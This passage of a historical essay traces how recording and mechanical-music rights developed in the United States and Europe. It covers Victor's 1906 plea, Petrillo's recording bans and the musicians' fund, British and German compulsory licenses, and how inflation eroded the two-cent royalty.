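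Pettit also made an artistic case. A record, he told the House and Senate Committees on Patents, was "a picture of the voice". Another pianist could play the same notes as Ignacy Paderewski, but Paderewski's personality would be missing. Caruso and a concert-hall singer would make very different records of the same selection from *Rigoletto*. Pettit thought copyright should protect this individuality even if the music was old and free for anyone to use. Unlike the music of mechanical organs and pianos, he argued, a record captured every inflection of a particular performance.

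To show that the Constitution allowed this, Pettit cited the Supreme Court's decision in the Sarony case, which had treated a photograph as a "writing". The comparison was of limited help to performers, because the copyright in a portrait went to the photographer, and Pettit's description of a recording as a picture of the voice put Caruso in the position of the sitter.

Paul Fuller, who chaired a copyright committee of the New York bar association, answered that Pettit's suggestions were "vicious", though not intentionally so. He begged the committees to "let the copyright stop somewhere". He said that a record was already a patented device, and that the company that made it had borrowed, bought or stolen whatever was on it. He told them there was "nothing intellectual about it" apart from the science, which the patent covered.

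Fuller was right that Victor had neither written the song nor sung it. But Pettit's argument depended on what Caruso and Paderewski added, and Fuller did not explain why their contribution deserved no protection. Copyright law already protected arrangements of existing music, so a work did not have to be wholly new. Fuller's objection was a more convincing reason to deny Victor the right than to deny that there was anything to protect.

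Pettit's amendments did not specify who would own the right, but his testimony suggests that it would usually have been the company. He said that manufacturers should be entitled to register "the particular records which they prepare". When Representative Robert Bonynge asked whether a lecturer who had recorded a lecture for one company could still record it for another, Pettit replied that this would depend entirely on the contract. A star might have insisted on a share of the copyright, but a singer on salary probably could not have, and the bill already provided for works copyrighted by an author's employer. Performers might still have gained indirectly, because a company that did not fear copyists could afford to pay them more.

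Victor seems to have been thinking mainly of its stars. Mathieu's *The Injustice of the Thing* cites a letter to the committees from George Furniss of the Music Publishers' Association about R. L. Thomae, who represented Victor at the conferences that drafted the bill. Thomae had written his own bill to protect the performances of Victor's highly paid artists, but dropped it after receiving assurances that the conference bill would protect his interests too. The bill that reached Congress did not list records among the works it protected, so Pettit may have been asking for something Victor thought it had already secured. The House committee chose to leave the records themselves outside copyright, so he did not get it.

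### The musicians' union in 1906

The Librarian of Congress had invited nearly thirty organizations to the conferences. The list includes the printers' union and a council of lithographic trades, but not the American Federation of Musicians, the national union founded in 1896. The federation seems to have taken no position on the bill between 1906 and 1909. It knew about recording, since Issler was a charter member and other studio musicians belonged. But The Syncopated Times finds that none of the performers' unions of the period tried to regulate studio work. It describes Frank Banta, a studio pianist and union member who died in 1903, as the first victim of overwork in the phonograph business.

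The union had little obvious reason to get involved. Its members stood to gain nothing from the bill unless they also composed, and jobs were not yet disappearing in large numbers. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the union, Leiter (1953) argues that the phonograph helped musicians at first. Records replaced live players on many occasions, but they also led a large public to enjoy music and so increased the demand for performances. Leiter gives no figures for this, though it fits the growth in theater work over the next two decades. The union did not want a right in recordings until long after Congress had settled the law without one.

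### The lost theater and radio jobs

Mechanical music replaced professional musicians in theaters, though Sousa had expected it to drive out amateurs. Silent films needed live accompaniment, and by 1926 American theaters employed 22,000 musicians, about a fifth of the union's members. That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronized a phonograph disk with the film.

According to Leiter, a theater orchestra of fifteen, at an average of $60 a week each, cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large theater was a one-time purchase of at most $15,000. Theaters still employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929 but fewer than 14,000 a year later, and the number then settled at around 5,000. The Depression added to the losses, but the jobs did not return when it ended. Hollywood's studios needed only about 200 musicians to record the new soundtracks. These musicians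 earned $500 a week, far more than most of the players they replaced.

Some locals, notably St. Louis, wanted members to stop recording. The union's president, Joseph Weber, refused because he thought nobody could block a new technology permanently. Instead, the union spent nearly a million dollars over two years campaigning against what it, like Sousa, called "canned music". More than three million people returned coupons to join its Music Defense League, which required no dues or promises. Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the loss of jobs slightly, but theater owners cared more about the cost of an orchestra.

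Radio stations also began to use records in place of musicians, and some deliberately passed records off as live performances. Musicians tried to control this by having record companies print a restriction on the label. Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* describes a test case brought by the bandleader Fred Waring, who had insisted on such a notice when he recorded for Victor in 1932. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that musicians could prevent unauthorized use of their recordings. But in 1940 a federal appeals court held that an orchestra leader's property in a performance ended when the record was sold. A station could then buy one disk and broadcast it as often as it liked, and performers had no remedy like the one Congress had given composers against unpaid copying.

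The union also tried bargaining. In 1937 it threatened a national radio strike, and the networks and their affiliates agreed to spend $2 million a year on staff musicians on top of the $3.5 million they were already spending. The Department of Justice advised that the agreements were illegal, and nobody renewed them when they expired in 1940.

### The recording ban of 1942

James Caesar Petrillo, who became president of the union in 1940, had argued since 1929 that musicians were destroying their own jobs. *The silence was deafening*, from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, quotes him as saying that the iceman had not created the refrigerator, and that only in music did "the workman create the machine which destroys him". This was often untrue of individual musicians, since the player who made a record and the player who lost work to it were usually different people. The argument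 made more sense for the union, which represented both and could tell those who made records to stop for the sake of those who lost work.

Petrillo had already tried this in Chicago, where he kept local musicians out of the studios for eighteen months in 1937 and 1938, which cost them about $250,000 in wages. In June 1942 he notified the companies that from August 1 no member anywhere would make records or transcriptions, the special disks produced for radio stations. The union exempted recordings for the government's war effort, and for the first month it also allowed transcriptions that stations would play once and destroy. Singers did not belong to the union and could go on recording.

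The purpose of the ban is disputed. Brooks (1997), reviewing James Kraft's history *Stage to Studio*, writes that Petrillo simply wanted to destroy the recording industry. The union's refusal to negotiate for the first six months supports this view. But Petrillo had told the union's 1942 convention that he would allow recording if the companies could guarantee that people would use the records only at home, and Leiter reports that his real target was the radio stations. In February 1943 the union asked for a fee on every record, which would have made no sense if it wanted the industry to close.

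If radio was Petrillo's target, putting pressure on the record companies was an awkward way to reach it. About 80 percent of records went to homes, 19 percent to jukeboxes and only 1 percent to radio stations, and the companies had no legal power to stop stations from broadcasting those records. Petrillo pressured the companies because they, unlike most stations, could not do without his union's members.

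The record companies managed without union musicians for some time. University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* describes how they stockpiled recordings in the weeks before the ban began and searched their old catalogs for possible hits. During the ban they reissued older records and hired singers to imitate instrumental backing, until Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop. They tried harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union did not cover, and issued a few "bootleg" records by musicians using false names. The British musicians' union helped Petrillo by blocking record exports to America, though some records arrived from Mexico and Cuba. The war also made the ban easier to bear, because shellac, an ingredient of every disk, came from India and was so scarce that the companies could not have produced at full capacity anyway.

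The public largely opposed the union. In a Gallup poll at the end of summer 1942, 73 percent wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo, and 12 percent did not. The Department of Justice had already sought an injunction under antitrust law, but the courts treated the ban as a labor dispute and refused to grant one.

Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and most of the other companies accepted similar terms. Columbia, RCA Victor and the transcription division of the NBC radio network held out and took their case to the National War Labor Board. Columbia and Victor were affiliated with the CBS and NBC networks, and feared that if they paid the union a royalty, it would demand one from the networks too. In June 1944 the board ordered the musicians back to work but also told the companies to negotiate contributions to a fund. The union refused to return without a signed contract.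 On October 4 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply. Petrillo had once said he would end the ban at the president's request, but by then he was unwilling to give the holdouts better terms than the other companies had accepted.

The government had failed to end the ban, but competition pushed Columbia and Victor to settle in November 1944, more than twenty-seven months after the ban began. Shellac supplies had improved, Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had left Victor for Decca. According to the Motion Picture Herald (1944), Columbia and Victor signed on a Saturday night, and Victor began recording at 1:43 the next afternoon.

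### The fund

Under the contracts, the companies paid the union from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, and 2.5 percent of the price on more expensive records. A song's copyright owner was still entitled to two cents a record, eight times the union's fee on a 35-cent disk. Musicians received the fee by contract, because they could refuse to play, and it would last only as long as the agreement did.

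The money went to a fund, not to the musicians who made the records, and the fund paid union members to give free concerts in schools, veterans' hospitals and other public places. The companies contributed more than $4.5 million in a little over four years, and Leiter reports that this paid for nearly 19,000 performances and more than 450,000 single engagements. At about ten dollars each, the engagements were welcome extra income but could not replace a theater job at $60 a week.

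Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo the "enemy" of recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban and then saw the royalties go elsewhere. This is a fair account of what they gave up, although in 1946 Petrillo won them a 37.5 percent raise, to $41.25 for a three-hour session. The fund makes more sense as compensation for the musicians whom records had displaced. It paid people whom the 1909 Act could not have helped even if Congress had adopted Victor's proposal, because a right in a recording would have belonged to the company or the performer, not to a band that lost an engagement because of the recording.

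### Congress's response

The Senate had begun investigating the union in August 1942, but Congress did not act until after the war, when it had other complaints about the union. Petrillo had kept school orchestras off network radio, including one from a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan. The union had also made stations pay for "standby" musicians who did not play. In April 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, widely known as the Anti-Petrillo Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed or to pay for the use of records. Petrillo tested the law by calling a strike at a Chicago station. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1947, but a lower court later acquitted him.

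The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general labor law, was a greater threat to the fund. It gave employers an equal say in running any union welfare fund and restricted benefits to employees of the companies that paid into it. When the recording contracts expired at the end of that year, Petrillo called a second ban. The companies had stockpiled so many recordings that, according to Leiter, the large ones would have lost money if the ban had ended immediately. It lasted until December 14, 1948, when the two sides agreed to put the royalties into a public trust. An independent trustee would spend the money on free concerts and could hire union or non-union musicians. The government accepted this as lawful, and the payments continued.

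The bans stopped most new recording by American instrumentalists, first for thirteen to twenty-seven months, depending on the company, and then for almost a year. People still bought records, and stations and jukeboxes still played them. The price of records did not rise after the 1944 settlement, so the settlement cost the stations nothing. By 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians steadily throughout the year. Brooks judges that such tactics were bound to fail in the long run but did win substantial royalty funds. Like composers in 1909, Petrillo's members had obtained a payment for the use of machines, but they gained no control over where the records were played.

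### Rights in recordings since 1972

Federal copyright first protected sound recordings in 1972, sixty-six years after Pettit asked for it. The law covered only recordings made on or after February 15 of that year, and it gave their owners, usually record companies, the right to stop others from duplicating them. This dealt with Victor's old complaint about copyists but not Petrillo's complaint about radio, because the new right did not extend to public performance.

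Congress added a limited performance right for digital transmissions in 1995. Michael Huppe heads SoundExchange, the nonprofit that collects the resulting royalties for performers and record companies. In Senate testimony, Huppe (2025) urged Congress to pass the American Music Fairness Act, which would extend the right to ordinary radio. Oxenford (2025) explains in *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act* that stations would owe the new royalty in addition to what they already pay composers and publishers. Opponents in Congress have introduced a resolution against any new charge on local stations.

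The campaign page *American Music Fairness Act*, on the Grammy website, says the present rule costs American artists more than $200 million a year in overseas royalties. The figure comes from supporters of the bill, but foreign governments have an obvious reason to withhold royalties from American performers when American stations pay none to theirs. Congress applied the same principle of reciprocity to foreign composers in 1909.

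The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2009, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to The Trichordist's *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026). The current bill was still pending in September 2026. Internet and satellite services paid performers for playing their records, while AM and FM stations paid songwriters and publishers but owed performers nothing.

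## How Britain and continental Europe settled the same dispute

In Europe the dispute over mechanical music began with the Swiss music box. Swiss makers produced about two million francs' worth in 1867, largely for export. France would not sign a trade agreement until Switzerland recognized the rights of French authors. In 1864 the Swiss conceded nearly everything, but the two governments expressly excluded music boxes.

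Switzerland won the same exemption in the Berne Convention of 1886. A closing protocol declared that making and selling instruments "for the mechanical reproduction of musical airs which are copyright" did not infringe musical copyright. The wording suited music boxes, which came with their tunes built in, better than player pianos, whose owners might go on buying rolls for years. When a London publisher sued over a roll, nobody had settled whether rolls sold separately counted as part of an instrument.

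### Boosey v. Whight

The publishing firm Boosey sued George Whight over piano rolls of three songs, including "My Lady's Bower" by the Irish songwriter Alice Davis, who wrote as Hope Temple. Whight argued that the rolls were "intended merely for causation and not for indication of the music", meaning that they were made to operate a machine, not to be read by a person.

In 1899, the court agreed that the holes did not infringe copyright, but found that Whight had infringed by copying the marks for speed and loudness onto the rolls. Cronin calls it a paradox that copying these secondary details was unlawful while copying the melody, harmony and rhythm was not. The result makes sense if copyright covered only what people read, because the person working the pedals read the printed marks but not the holes.

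The Court of Appeal ruled on the perforations in a judgment by Lindley, the Master of the Rolls, which Day later quoted at length in the American piano-roll case. Lindley held that Boosey had the exclusive right to copy the notes and signs on three sheets of paper, but no right over the sounds, private performance, or machinery that produced the sounds. He accepted that Whight's rolls were copies in one sense, since somebody had prepared them from the sheets. But British law treated sheet music as a kind of book, so he asked whether a roll copied the sheets as one might copy a book. Printing and photography counted as such copying, as would methods not yet invented, and even a perforated sheet might count if people sang or played from it. He held that a roll that "itself forms part of the mechanism" did not count.

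Judge Colt had made much the same distinction in Massachusetts in 1888, though Lindley said his court did not need to consider legal authority. The English case's influence on American courts is easier to trace, since both the court in *Stern v. Rosey* and the Supreme Court relied on it. But the American statute listed musical compositions separately from books, so Day could not rely on Lindley's reasoning alone.

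Whight was Aeolian's British dealer in 1899, according to a contributor to the Mechanical Music Digest, an enthusiasts' mailing list. If so, Aeolian's dealer was defending the free use of songs in London three years before Aeolian began paying for the opposite argument in New York.

### The Berlin revision

Germany had already tried a compromise in its 1901 copyright law. Manufacturers could put published music on disks, cylinders and rolls without paying, unless the instrument could vary loudness, duration and tempo so well that the result equaled a personal performance. This gave composers control over rolls for the Pianola, an American import, but not over gramophone records or music for the simpler instruments made in Leipzig. The law protected the words of a song in all cases, so a company that recorded a singer might need the lyricist's permission but not the composer's.

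When the Berne countries met in Berlin in 1908, they removed the 1886 exemption at Germany's request. Germany and Britain, which had large record industries, also proposed a compulsory license. France and Italy led the opposition, fearing that the license would end authors' rights. The compromise, Article 13, gave composers the exclusive right to authorize the adaptation of their music to machines and its public performance by machine. Each country could limit these rights, but only within its own territory. The new rights did not apply to music that manufacturers had already lawfully adapted.

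The territorial limit mattered to exporters because a record made under a German license could still be seized in a country where the composer had full control.

### Germany's "fair compensation"

Germany's new law took effect on September 9, 1910, the same day as the revised convention. Composers could keep their music off machines. But once a composer allowed someone else to reproduce a published piece commercially, any manufacturer based in Germany could demand similar permission in return for fair compensation, though the law set no rate.

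Le Droit d'Auteur (1910), the monthly journal of the Berne Union's office, reports that the Reichstag came close to setting a fixed rate. At first reading, its committee voted eight to four for 2 percent of the full retail price, with a minimum of one pfennig. Supporters said that with a known rate, manufacturers would not have to halt production of a popular tune while a judge decided what it was worth. The secretary of state for justice then intervened, and the committee went back to fair compensation with one abstention and no votes against.

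The opponents of a fixed rate argued that composers who had lost the power to refuse should at least have a say in the price. German patent law also had compulsory licenses, and nobody had thought of fixing those fees in advance. The rates suggested in committee ranged from 2 percent, which the manufacturers had recommended, to 20 percent, so any choice looked arbitrary. The committee also rejected the rule Representative Barchfeld had proposed in Washington, that every company pay what the first had agreed to pay, because the richest firms could then set a price their rivals could not afford.

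Experience with the Pianola apparently settled the matter. Its manufacturers had been negotiating with composers since 1901, and their business had grown anyway. Still, the law made them settle the fee, by agreement or in court, before they started production, although a judge could make interim orders. An American company, by contrast, could start once it had sent its notice.

Composers made other concessions. Anyone could play a lawfully made roll or record in public without further permission, so a German café owner with a gramophone owed composers nothing. Le Droit d'Auteur (1910) reported that French courts, by contrast, held unauthorized public performances on mechanical pianos unlawful under a law of 1791. The German government had wanted to let composers refuse a license for an instrument that played intolerably badly, but the committee unanimously removed this clause after manufacturers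 attacked it. Manufacturers in Baden also sought an exemption for exports to countries such as Russia, where German composers had no protection, but they failed to get it. American record companies had made a similar complaint about exports.

The law favored the manufacturers on older works. Music they had lawfully put on machines in Germany before May 1, 1909 stayed free permanently, except on instruments like the Pianola. If they had first used a piece between that date and September 1910, they could keep pressing from existing molds for six months.

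### Britain's percentage

Britain had strengthened its law against pirated sheet music in 1906, after the campaign that Sousa assisted, but the change did not cover rolls and records. The UK Parliament's *Copyright Act 1911* (1911) gave copyright owners the sole right to make "any record, perforated roll, cinematograph film, or other contrivance" that performed their music mechanically. As in the United States, after the first authorized recording, any other company could record the music if it gave notice and paid a royalty. The royalty was 2.5 percent of the ordinary retail price for the first two years and 5 percent after that.

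Some of the conditions avoided problems that arose under the American Act. The royalty was due on records sold, not on records made, so a company did not pay for unsold stock. If a disk had songs by two composers, they shared the percentage, but the company owed at least a halfpenny for each song. A company could not change or cut the music beyond what the machine reasonably required, unless the copyright owner had already accepted similar changes. An owner who failed to answer a company's inquiries in time was treated as having consented.

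The Board of Trade's *The Copyright Royalty System (Mechanical Musical Instruments) Regulations, 1912* also provided for adhesive labels, much like the royalty stamps that Congress had considered and dropped. The label had to be square, with its design inside a circle, and could not show the king's head or suggest that the buyer was paying a government duty.

British law differed most from American law in its treatment of older music. Congress gave nothing to owners of songs published before July 1909. In Britain, anyone could record an older work that was still in copyright without waiting for a first authorized use, but had to pay a royalty of 2.5 percent. If a record or roll of the work had lawfully been on sale before July 1910, payments began only in July 1913. The royalty went to the composer or the composer's heirs, even if the composer had sold the copyright to a publisher years before,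 and the publisher received none of it. Neither the American nor the German law did as much for composers who had sold their songs outright.

Both European laws also protected the recording itself, as Victor's lawyer had asked Congress to do in 1906. Britain gave the owner of the original plate, normally the record company, a fifty-year copyright, the term Victor had wanted. Germany treated the performer as the author of an arrangement. The Reichstag's committee refused the manufacturers' request to own this right themselves, but it assumed that a singer who accepted a fee for recording had tacitly transferred it. A German singer could therefore use the right to bargain, but one who recorded an ordinary session probably ended up no better off than a British singer.

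### A flat fee and a percentage compared

At the exchange rate of the time, two American cents were worth just under one British penny. The table applies both systems to records with one copyrighted song. It uses illustrative prices of one shilling and sixpence (eighteen pence) for a cheap record and ten shillings for an expensive one, then doubles both. The British figures include the halfpenny minimum and the rule that rounded fractions up to the next farthing, a quarter of a penny.

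| Retail price | British royalty at 2.5 percent | British royalty at 5 percent | American fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s. 6d. | ½d. | 1d. | about 1d. |
| 10s. | 3d. | 6d. | about 1d. |
| 3s. (cheap record, price doubled) | 1d. | 2d. | about 1d. |
| £1 (expensive record, price doubled) | 6d. | 1s. | about 1d. |

The full British rate and the American fee were almost equal on the cheap record, but on the expensive one the British owner received six times as much as the American owner. When prices doubled, the British royalty doubled too, while the American fee stayed at two cents and fell from about 5.5 percent of the cheap record's price to 2.7 percent. If general inflation caused the increase, those two cents would also buy only half as much as before.

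When the British royalty was 5 percent, the flat fee paid copyright owners more on any record costing fifteen pence or less, and it did not fall when companies cut prices. The record companies that complained to Congress about paying two cents on cheap disks would have preferred the British system, at least for those disks.

The British rate was also easier to change. After seven years the Board of Trade could hold a public inquiry and propose a new rate, subject to Parliament's approval. Parliament raised the rate in 1928, and the High Court of Australia later considered whether the increase applied in Australia. The American Act had no such procedure, so only Congress could change the two-cent rate.

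### How much Europe copied

In a footnote to his study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, Henn writes that several foreign countries patterned their compulsory licenses on the American one. This is plausible for Britain, whose license also combined a notice with a royalty fixed by law and depended on the owner's "consent or acquiescence", which is close to the American wording. But Britain had supported a compulsory license in Berlin before Congress passed its Act. It also chose a different kind of royalty and treated older music differently.

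Henn's statement does not fit Germany well. Le Droit d'Auteur (1910) explains that the German bill revived a proposal the government had written for the Berlin conference of 1908, several months before the American Act. German officials could have known about the American bills of spring 1908 or the hearings of 1906, so they may have taken the idea in some form from the United States. But the Reichstag's committee discussed and rejected the American fixed fee. The two countries cooperated once both laws existed. In December 1910 the American president extended the Act's provisions on mechanical music to German subjects, according to Le Droit d'Auteur (1911).

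Germany and Britain also wanted a license, which Aeolian's contracts cannot explain. Europeans feared monopoly too, and they had some reason to. In Paris in the 1850s, the Escudier brothers, who were music publishers, took action against Alexandre Debain, whose mechanical piano played from studded boards. Debain settled by paying them for the exclusive right to use their music, and then sued his competitors. Smaller German manufacturers were willing to pay composers but feared that large firms would buy up the rights. A member of the Reichstag's committee pointed to an Italian company that had acquired the rights of well-known composers and was the only one making mechanical reproductions of their music. This may have been Fonotipia, whose contract with a Berlin publisher had also worried Congress.

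Yet Italy, where that company operated, opposed the license in Berlin, so a monopoly was evidently not enough to persuade a government to adopt a license. Germany and Britain, like the United States, also had a large industry that had grown up using music without paying for it. The German government said openly that it was limiting composers' rights because the national industry needed those limits. In the United States, Aeolian's contracts gave manufacturers their best argument for a license, but they would probably have asked for one anyway.

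## What happened after 1909 to composers' pay, the machines and home music

Player pianos continued to spread despite the two-cent royalty, which took effect in 1909. *1909 Production of Player Pianos* (Finger, 2001), citing a 1914 reference book, reports that American factories made 34,495 pianos that year that contained a player mechanism or could take one, plus 10,898 separate attachments. Players were then about a tenth of the country's new pianos. A sales chart by the historian Craig Roell, as summarized by a contributor to the Mechanical Music Digest, puts their share at half by 1919.

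### Player pianos, records and radio

*Total Production of Player Pianos* (Dyer, 2001) includes the Census Bureau's figures for the 1920s, which come at two-year intervals. The column for other pianos is the total minus player pianos.

| Year | Player pianos | Other pianos | Players' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 34,495 | roughly 340,000 | 9 percent |
| 1921 | 114,288 | 106,922 | 52 percent |
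| 1923 | 194,855 | 152,734 | 56 percent |
| 1925 | 168,393 | 138,191 | 55 percent |
| 1927 | 95,454 | 122,686 | 44 percent |
| 1929 | 37,004 | 93,969 | 28 percent |
| 1931 | 2,744 | 48,626 | 5 percent |

According to slightly different government figures, printed with Tuttle (2001), *Annual Player Piano Production Overseas*, the industry made 205,556 player pianos at its peak in 1923 and 418 in 1935.

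The player piano was in decline before the Depression finished it. Output in 1929 was 81 percent below its peak, even though the stock market did not crash until the end of October. The National Park Service's *Player Piano* reasonably calls the crash the final blow, after the phonograph and radio.

It is harder to divide the blame between the phonograph and radio. The note printed with Tuttle puts more of it on the electric phonograph, which arrived around 1926, arguing that until then only a piano could play loudly enough for a lively dance. The timing fits, because output of player pianos fell by 14 percent between 1923 and 1925 and then by 43 percent in the next two years. Radio manufacturers made fewer sets in 1927 than in 1925, as The Talking Machine World's *Radio Production for 1927* reported, although people still had the sets they had bought earlier. Factories made about 1.9 million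 sets with tubes in 1927 and, according to the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1930), 4.9 million in 1929, while output of player pianos fell by another 61 percent. The phonograph probably did more of the damage before 1927 and radio more of it afterward.

Fashion may have mattered too. A contributor to the Mechanical Music Digest compares the player piano to the toy that every child must have one Christmas and nobody wants the next.

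The talking-machine business grew even faster than the player piano after 1909. Complete machines and records were worth about $10.4 million at the factory that year. A newspaper item headed *Phonographs* put the 1919 figure at about $159 million, roughly eight times as much after adjusting for consumer prices, which had nearly doubled. The value fell to about $98.4 million in a later census, but the writer attributed the drop to lower prices and said the factories were making more machines and records than before. Radio had overtaken the phonograph by 1929, but manufacturers that year still made 600,872 phonographs and another 152,106 combined with radios, together more than twice as many as the talking machines they had made in 1909.

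The royalty probably had little to do with the player piano's fall, because the same two-cent fee applied to records, and by 1923 inflation had cut it to about half its original value.

About ten years after the Act, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Aeolian for price-fixing and other antitrust violations and ordered it to stop, as Mostly IP History recounts. The company outlasted the player pianos that made it famous, but went bankrupt in 1985 after a series of mergers.

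### What inflation did to two cents

Congress left the fee at two cents until 1978. By then, copyright owners would have needed about 14.5 cents to match the buying power of two cents in 1909, based on the price index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index 1800* (2 × 196.0 ÷ 27). This figure is approximate because the index for years before 1913 is an estimate.

| Year | Price index | Value of two cents in 1909 money | Fee needed to match two cents in 1909 |
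|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 27 | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 1920 | 60.2 | 0.9 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 1933 | 38.9 | 1.4 cents | 2.9 cents |
| 1956 | 81.7 | 0.7 cents | 6.1 cents |
| 1978 | 196.0 | 0.3 cents | 14.5 cents |

The fee had lost more than half its buying power by 1920. Falling prices in the early 1930s restored some of it, but by 1978 the loss had reached about 86 percent.

The Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) sets the 2026 rate for each song on a physical record or permanent download at 13.1 cents, or 2.52 cents per minute or part of a minute for songs longer than five minutes. Matching the value of two cents in 1909 would take about 74 cents, so a song of five minutes or less earns its owner less than a fifth of the original fee in real terms. The rate now rises with consumer prices each year, which would have spared copyright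 owners most of the loss between 1909 and 1978.

Growth in record sales more than made up for the loss on each record. If a two-cent royalty had been due on all 27 million records and blanks made in 1909, copyright owners would have received about $544,000. In 1956 they received some $9.75 million, or about $3.2 million in 1909 money, roughly six times the 1909 figure.

### Who got the money in 1956

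The 1956 figure comes from a 1958 study by William Blaisdell, an economist at the Copyright Office. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary published the study together with Henn's. Blaisdell worked mostly from trade sources and presented his totals as estimates. Customers spent about $325 million on records in 1956, and the record companies received about $150 million of that.

| Recipient | Amount from record sales, 1956 |
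|---|---|
| Recording artists, including accompanists | $19.5 million |
| Songwriters | $4.75 million |
| Music publishers | $4.75 million |
| Record companies, as profit | $6 million |
| Collection of royalties | $0.25 million |
| Record companies' other costs | $114.75 million |

Performers gained no right from the 1909 Act, but record companies paid them twice as much as songwriters and publishers combined. The money was divided unevenly. Well-known singers could get guaranteed annual payments, while the musicians' union reported that its members earned only $4.2 million from recording in 1955.

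The 1909 law left songwriters to negotiate their own share of the royalty. In 1931 they formed the Songwriters Protective Association, and by the 1950s its standard contract promised them at least half of what the publisher collected from record companies. But one industry source told Blaisdell that most hits at the time came from writers outside the association.

In practice the two cents had become a maximum. Record companies and publishers rarely used the Act's procedure, which required registered letters and monthly reports. A company usually got its license from the office of Harry Fox, who collected royalties for publishers and checked the companies' books, and it usually paid less than the legal fee. On long-playing records the custom was a quarter of a cent per minute, with a minimum of two cents a side. Six songs on a twenty-minute side would share five cents, or less than a cent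 each. Publishers occasionally charged nothing to get a star to record a new song.

They accepted these terms because good recordings were scarcer than songs. Record companies considered about fifty compositions for each one they chose, and the Copyright Office registered more than 58,000 musical works in the year to June 1956. The license also prevented publishers from promising a company that no competitor would record the same song, which would have been the most valuable thing they could offer. Blaisdell found that as many as fifteen or twenty companies might issue versions of a hit. This was good for a publisher who already had a hit, but it gave the first company little reason to pay much for an unknown song.

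### The argument over a low rate

Ralph Peer, a music publisher who commented on Blaisdell's study, asked readers to imagine the outcry if Congress had fixed the maximum price of butter at fifteen cents a pound in 1909 and left it there. He estimated that music publishers were getting only a third to a half of what they could have earned in an open market. He argued that if Congress feared monopoly, it could have banned exclusive licenses without also setting a price.

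Many licenses were below the two-cent limit, which suggests that the limit was not the main thing holding down publishers' income, as Peer's complaint implied. In 1956 a higher limit would have made little difference to those songs. Peer had a stronger case against the compulsory license as a whole, because the loss of exclusivity weakened publishers even when they bargained below the limit. Film producers could not use the compulsory license, and they paid from $500 to $20,000 for a song in a theatrical picture. At two cents a record, it would have taken a million records to earn $20,000. But the film fee usually included the right to perform the song in theaters, so the two payments are not directly comparable.

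Publishers and record companies had come close to replacing the fixed price thirty years earlier. The Talking Machine World (1928) covered hearings at which speakers recalled that both sides had agreed the year before that a copyright owner who licensed one company would have to license any other responsible company at the same rate, whatever that rate was. Representative Barchfeld had proposed a similar rule in December 1908. The plan would have kept a single company from monopolizing popular music and let the price rise with inflation, but the two sides still disagreed about the bill, and the two-cent fee survived.

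Ernest Meyers, a lawyer who wanted to keep the license, replied that it had built the record industry. He said a new company could start with a few appealing singers and songs that were already popular, but without the license the big companies would buy up the best material. He noted that the industry had grown from three companies to 2,191, and that twenty-three of them had recently issued versions of the score of *Gigi*. He also thought fixed royalties kept records cheap for teenagers.

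Meyers's count of companies probably overstated how many were selling records. He counted the firms that had agreed to pay into the musicians' trust fund, and Blaisdell noted that about nine in ten of those on an earlier list had reported no sales in the second half of 1955. Four companies probably accounted for 80 to 85 percent of production. Blaisdell also doubted that the royalty had much effect on the price of records. He calculated that doubling it might raise the average wholesale price from about 48 cents to 52. And if exclusive licenses did reduce the number of versions of each hit, companies might record a wider range of songs.

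Blaisdell concluded that no company could now monopolize popular music, with or without the license. George Frost, another commentator on the study, thought anyone who still supported the license would need a different reason from the one Congress gave in 1909.

The law professor Jacob Victor argues in *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (2020) that the main function of these licenses has been to adjust the balance between paying creators and giving the public access to their work. He disputes the usual view that they exist only to save the trouble of negotiating with many owners. In his account, regulators often chose low rates on purpose so that new ways of distributing music could flourish, "from the player piano to digital radio". He thinks recent laws have wrongly required regulators to imitate market prices, which has made royalties too expensive for streaming services.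 Victor had represented a participant in a 2018 rate-setting case, though he writes that he relied only on public information.

Victor's theory describes the effect of the 1909 rate better than its purpose. Player pianos and records flourished while the fee was low and predictable. But the House committee called two cents a "reasonable royalty" and an "adequate return", as Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary notes, and did not think it was asking composers to subsidize the machines. In 2004, the *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, the Register of Copyrights, still gave fear of monopoly as the reason for the license. By 1978, the rate was also much lower in real terms than the one Congress had chosen, mostly because of inflation. The record companies, which worked hard to keep the license, had no reason to object.

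Peer warned that underpaying composers would reduce the supply of popular music, and Sousa had made a similar threat in 1906. The 58,000 registrations in 1956 make a general shortage hard to believe. The law professor Raustiala points out in *Scales of Justice* that the golden age of American songwriting did not end when the Supreme Court sided with the piano-roll makers in 1908. Better pay might still have produced more or better songs, but record companies were already turning most songs away.

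### Getting paid for performances

Composers eventually earned more from their right over public performances, which Congress had limited in 1909 to performances "for profit". A composer could hardly collect payment from every hotel and dance hall in the country, so in 1914 a group of them formed the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to collect on their behalf. ASCAP later began selling blanket licenses, which let a business play anything in the society's catalog for one fee.

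The courts first had to decide what "for profit" meant. Warfield describes an early case in which the orchestra leader at the Vanderbilt Hotel in New York played Sousa's march "From Maine to Oregon" in the dining room. Sousa's publisher, John Church, sued the Hilliard Hotel Company. The trial court ruled for Church, reasoning that a hotel would not pay for music unless it expected to gain something. The appeals court reversed the ruling in 1915 because diners paid for "what they order, and not for the music".

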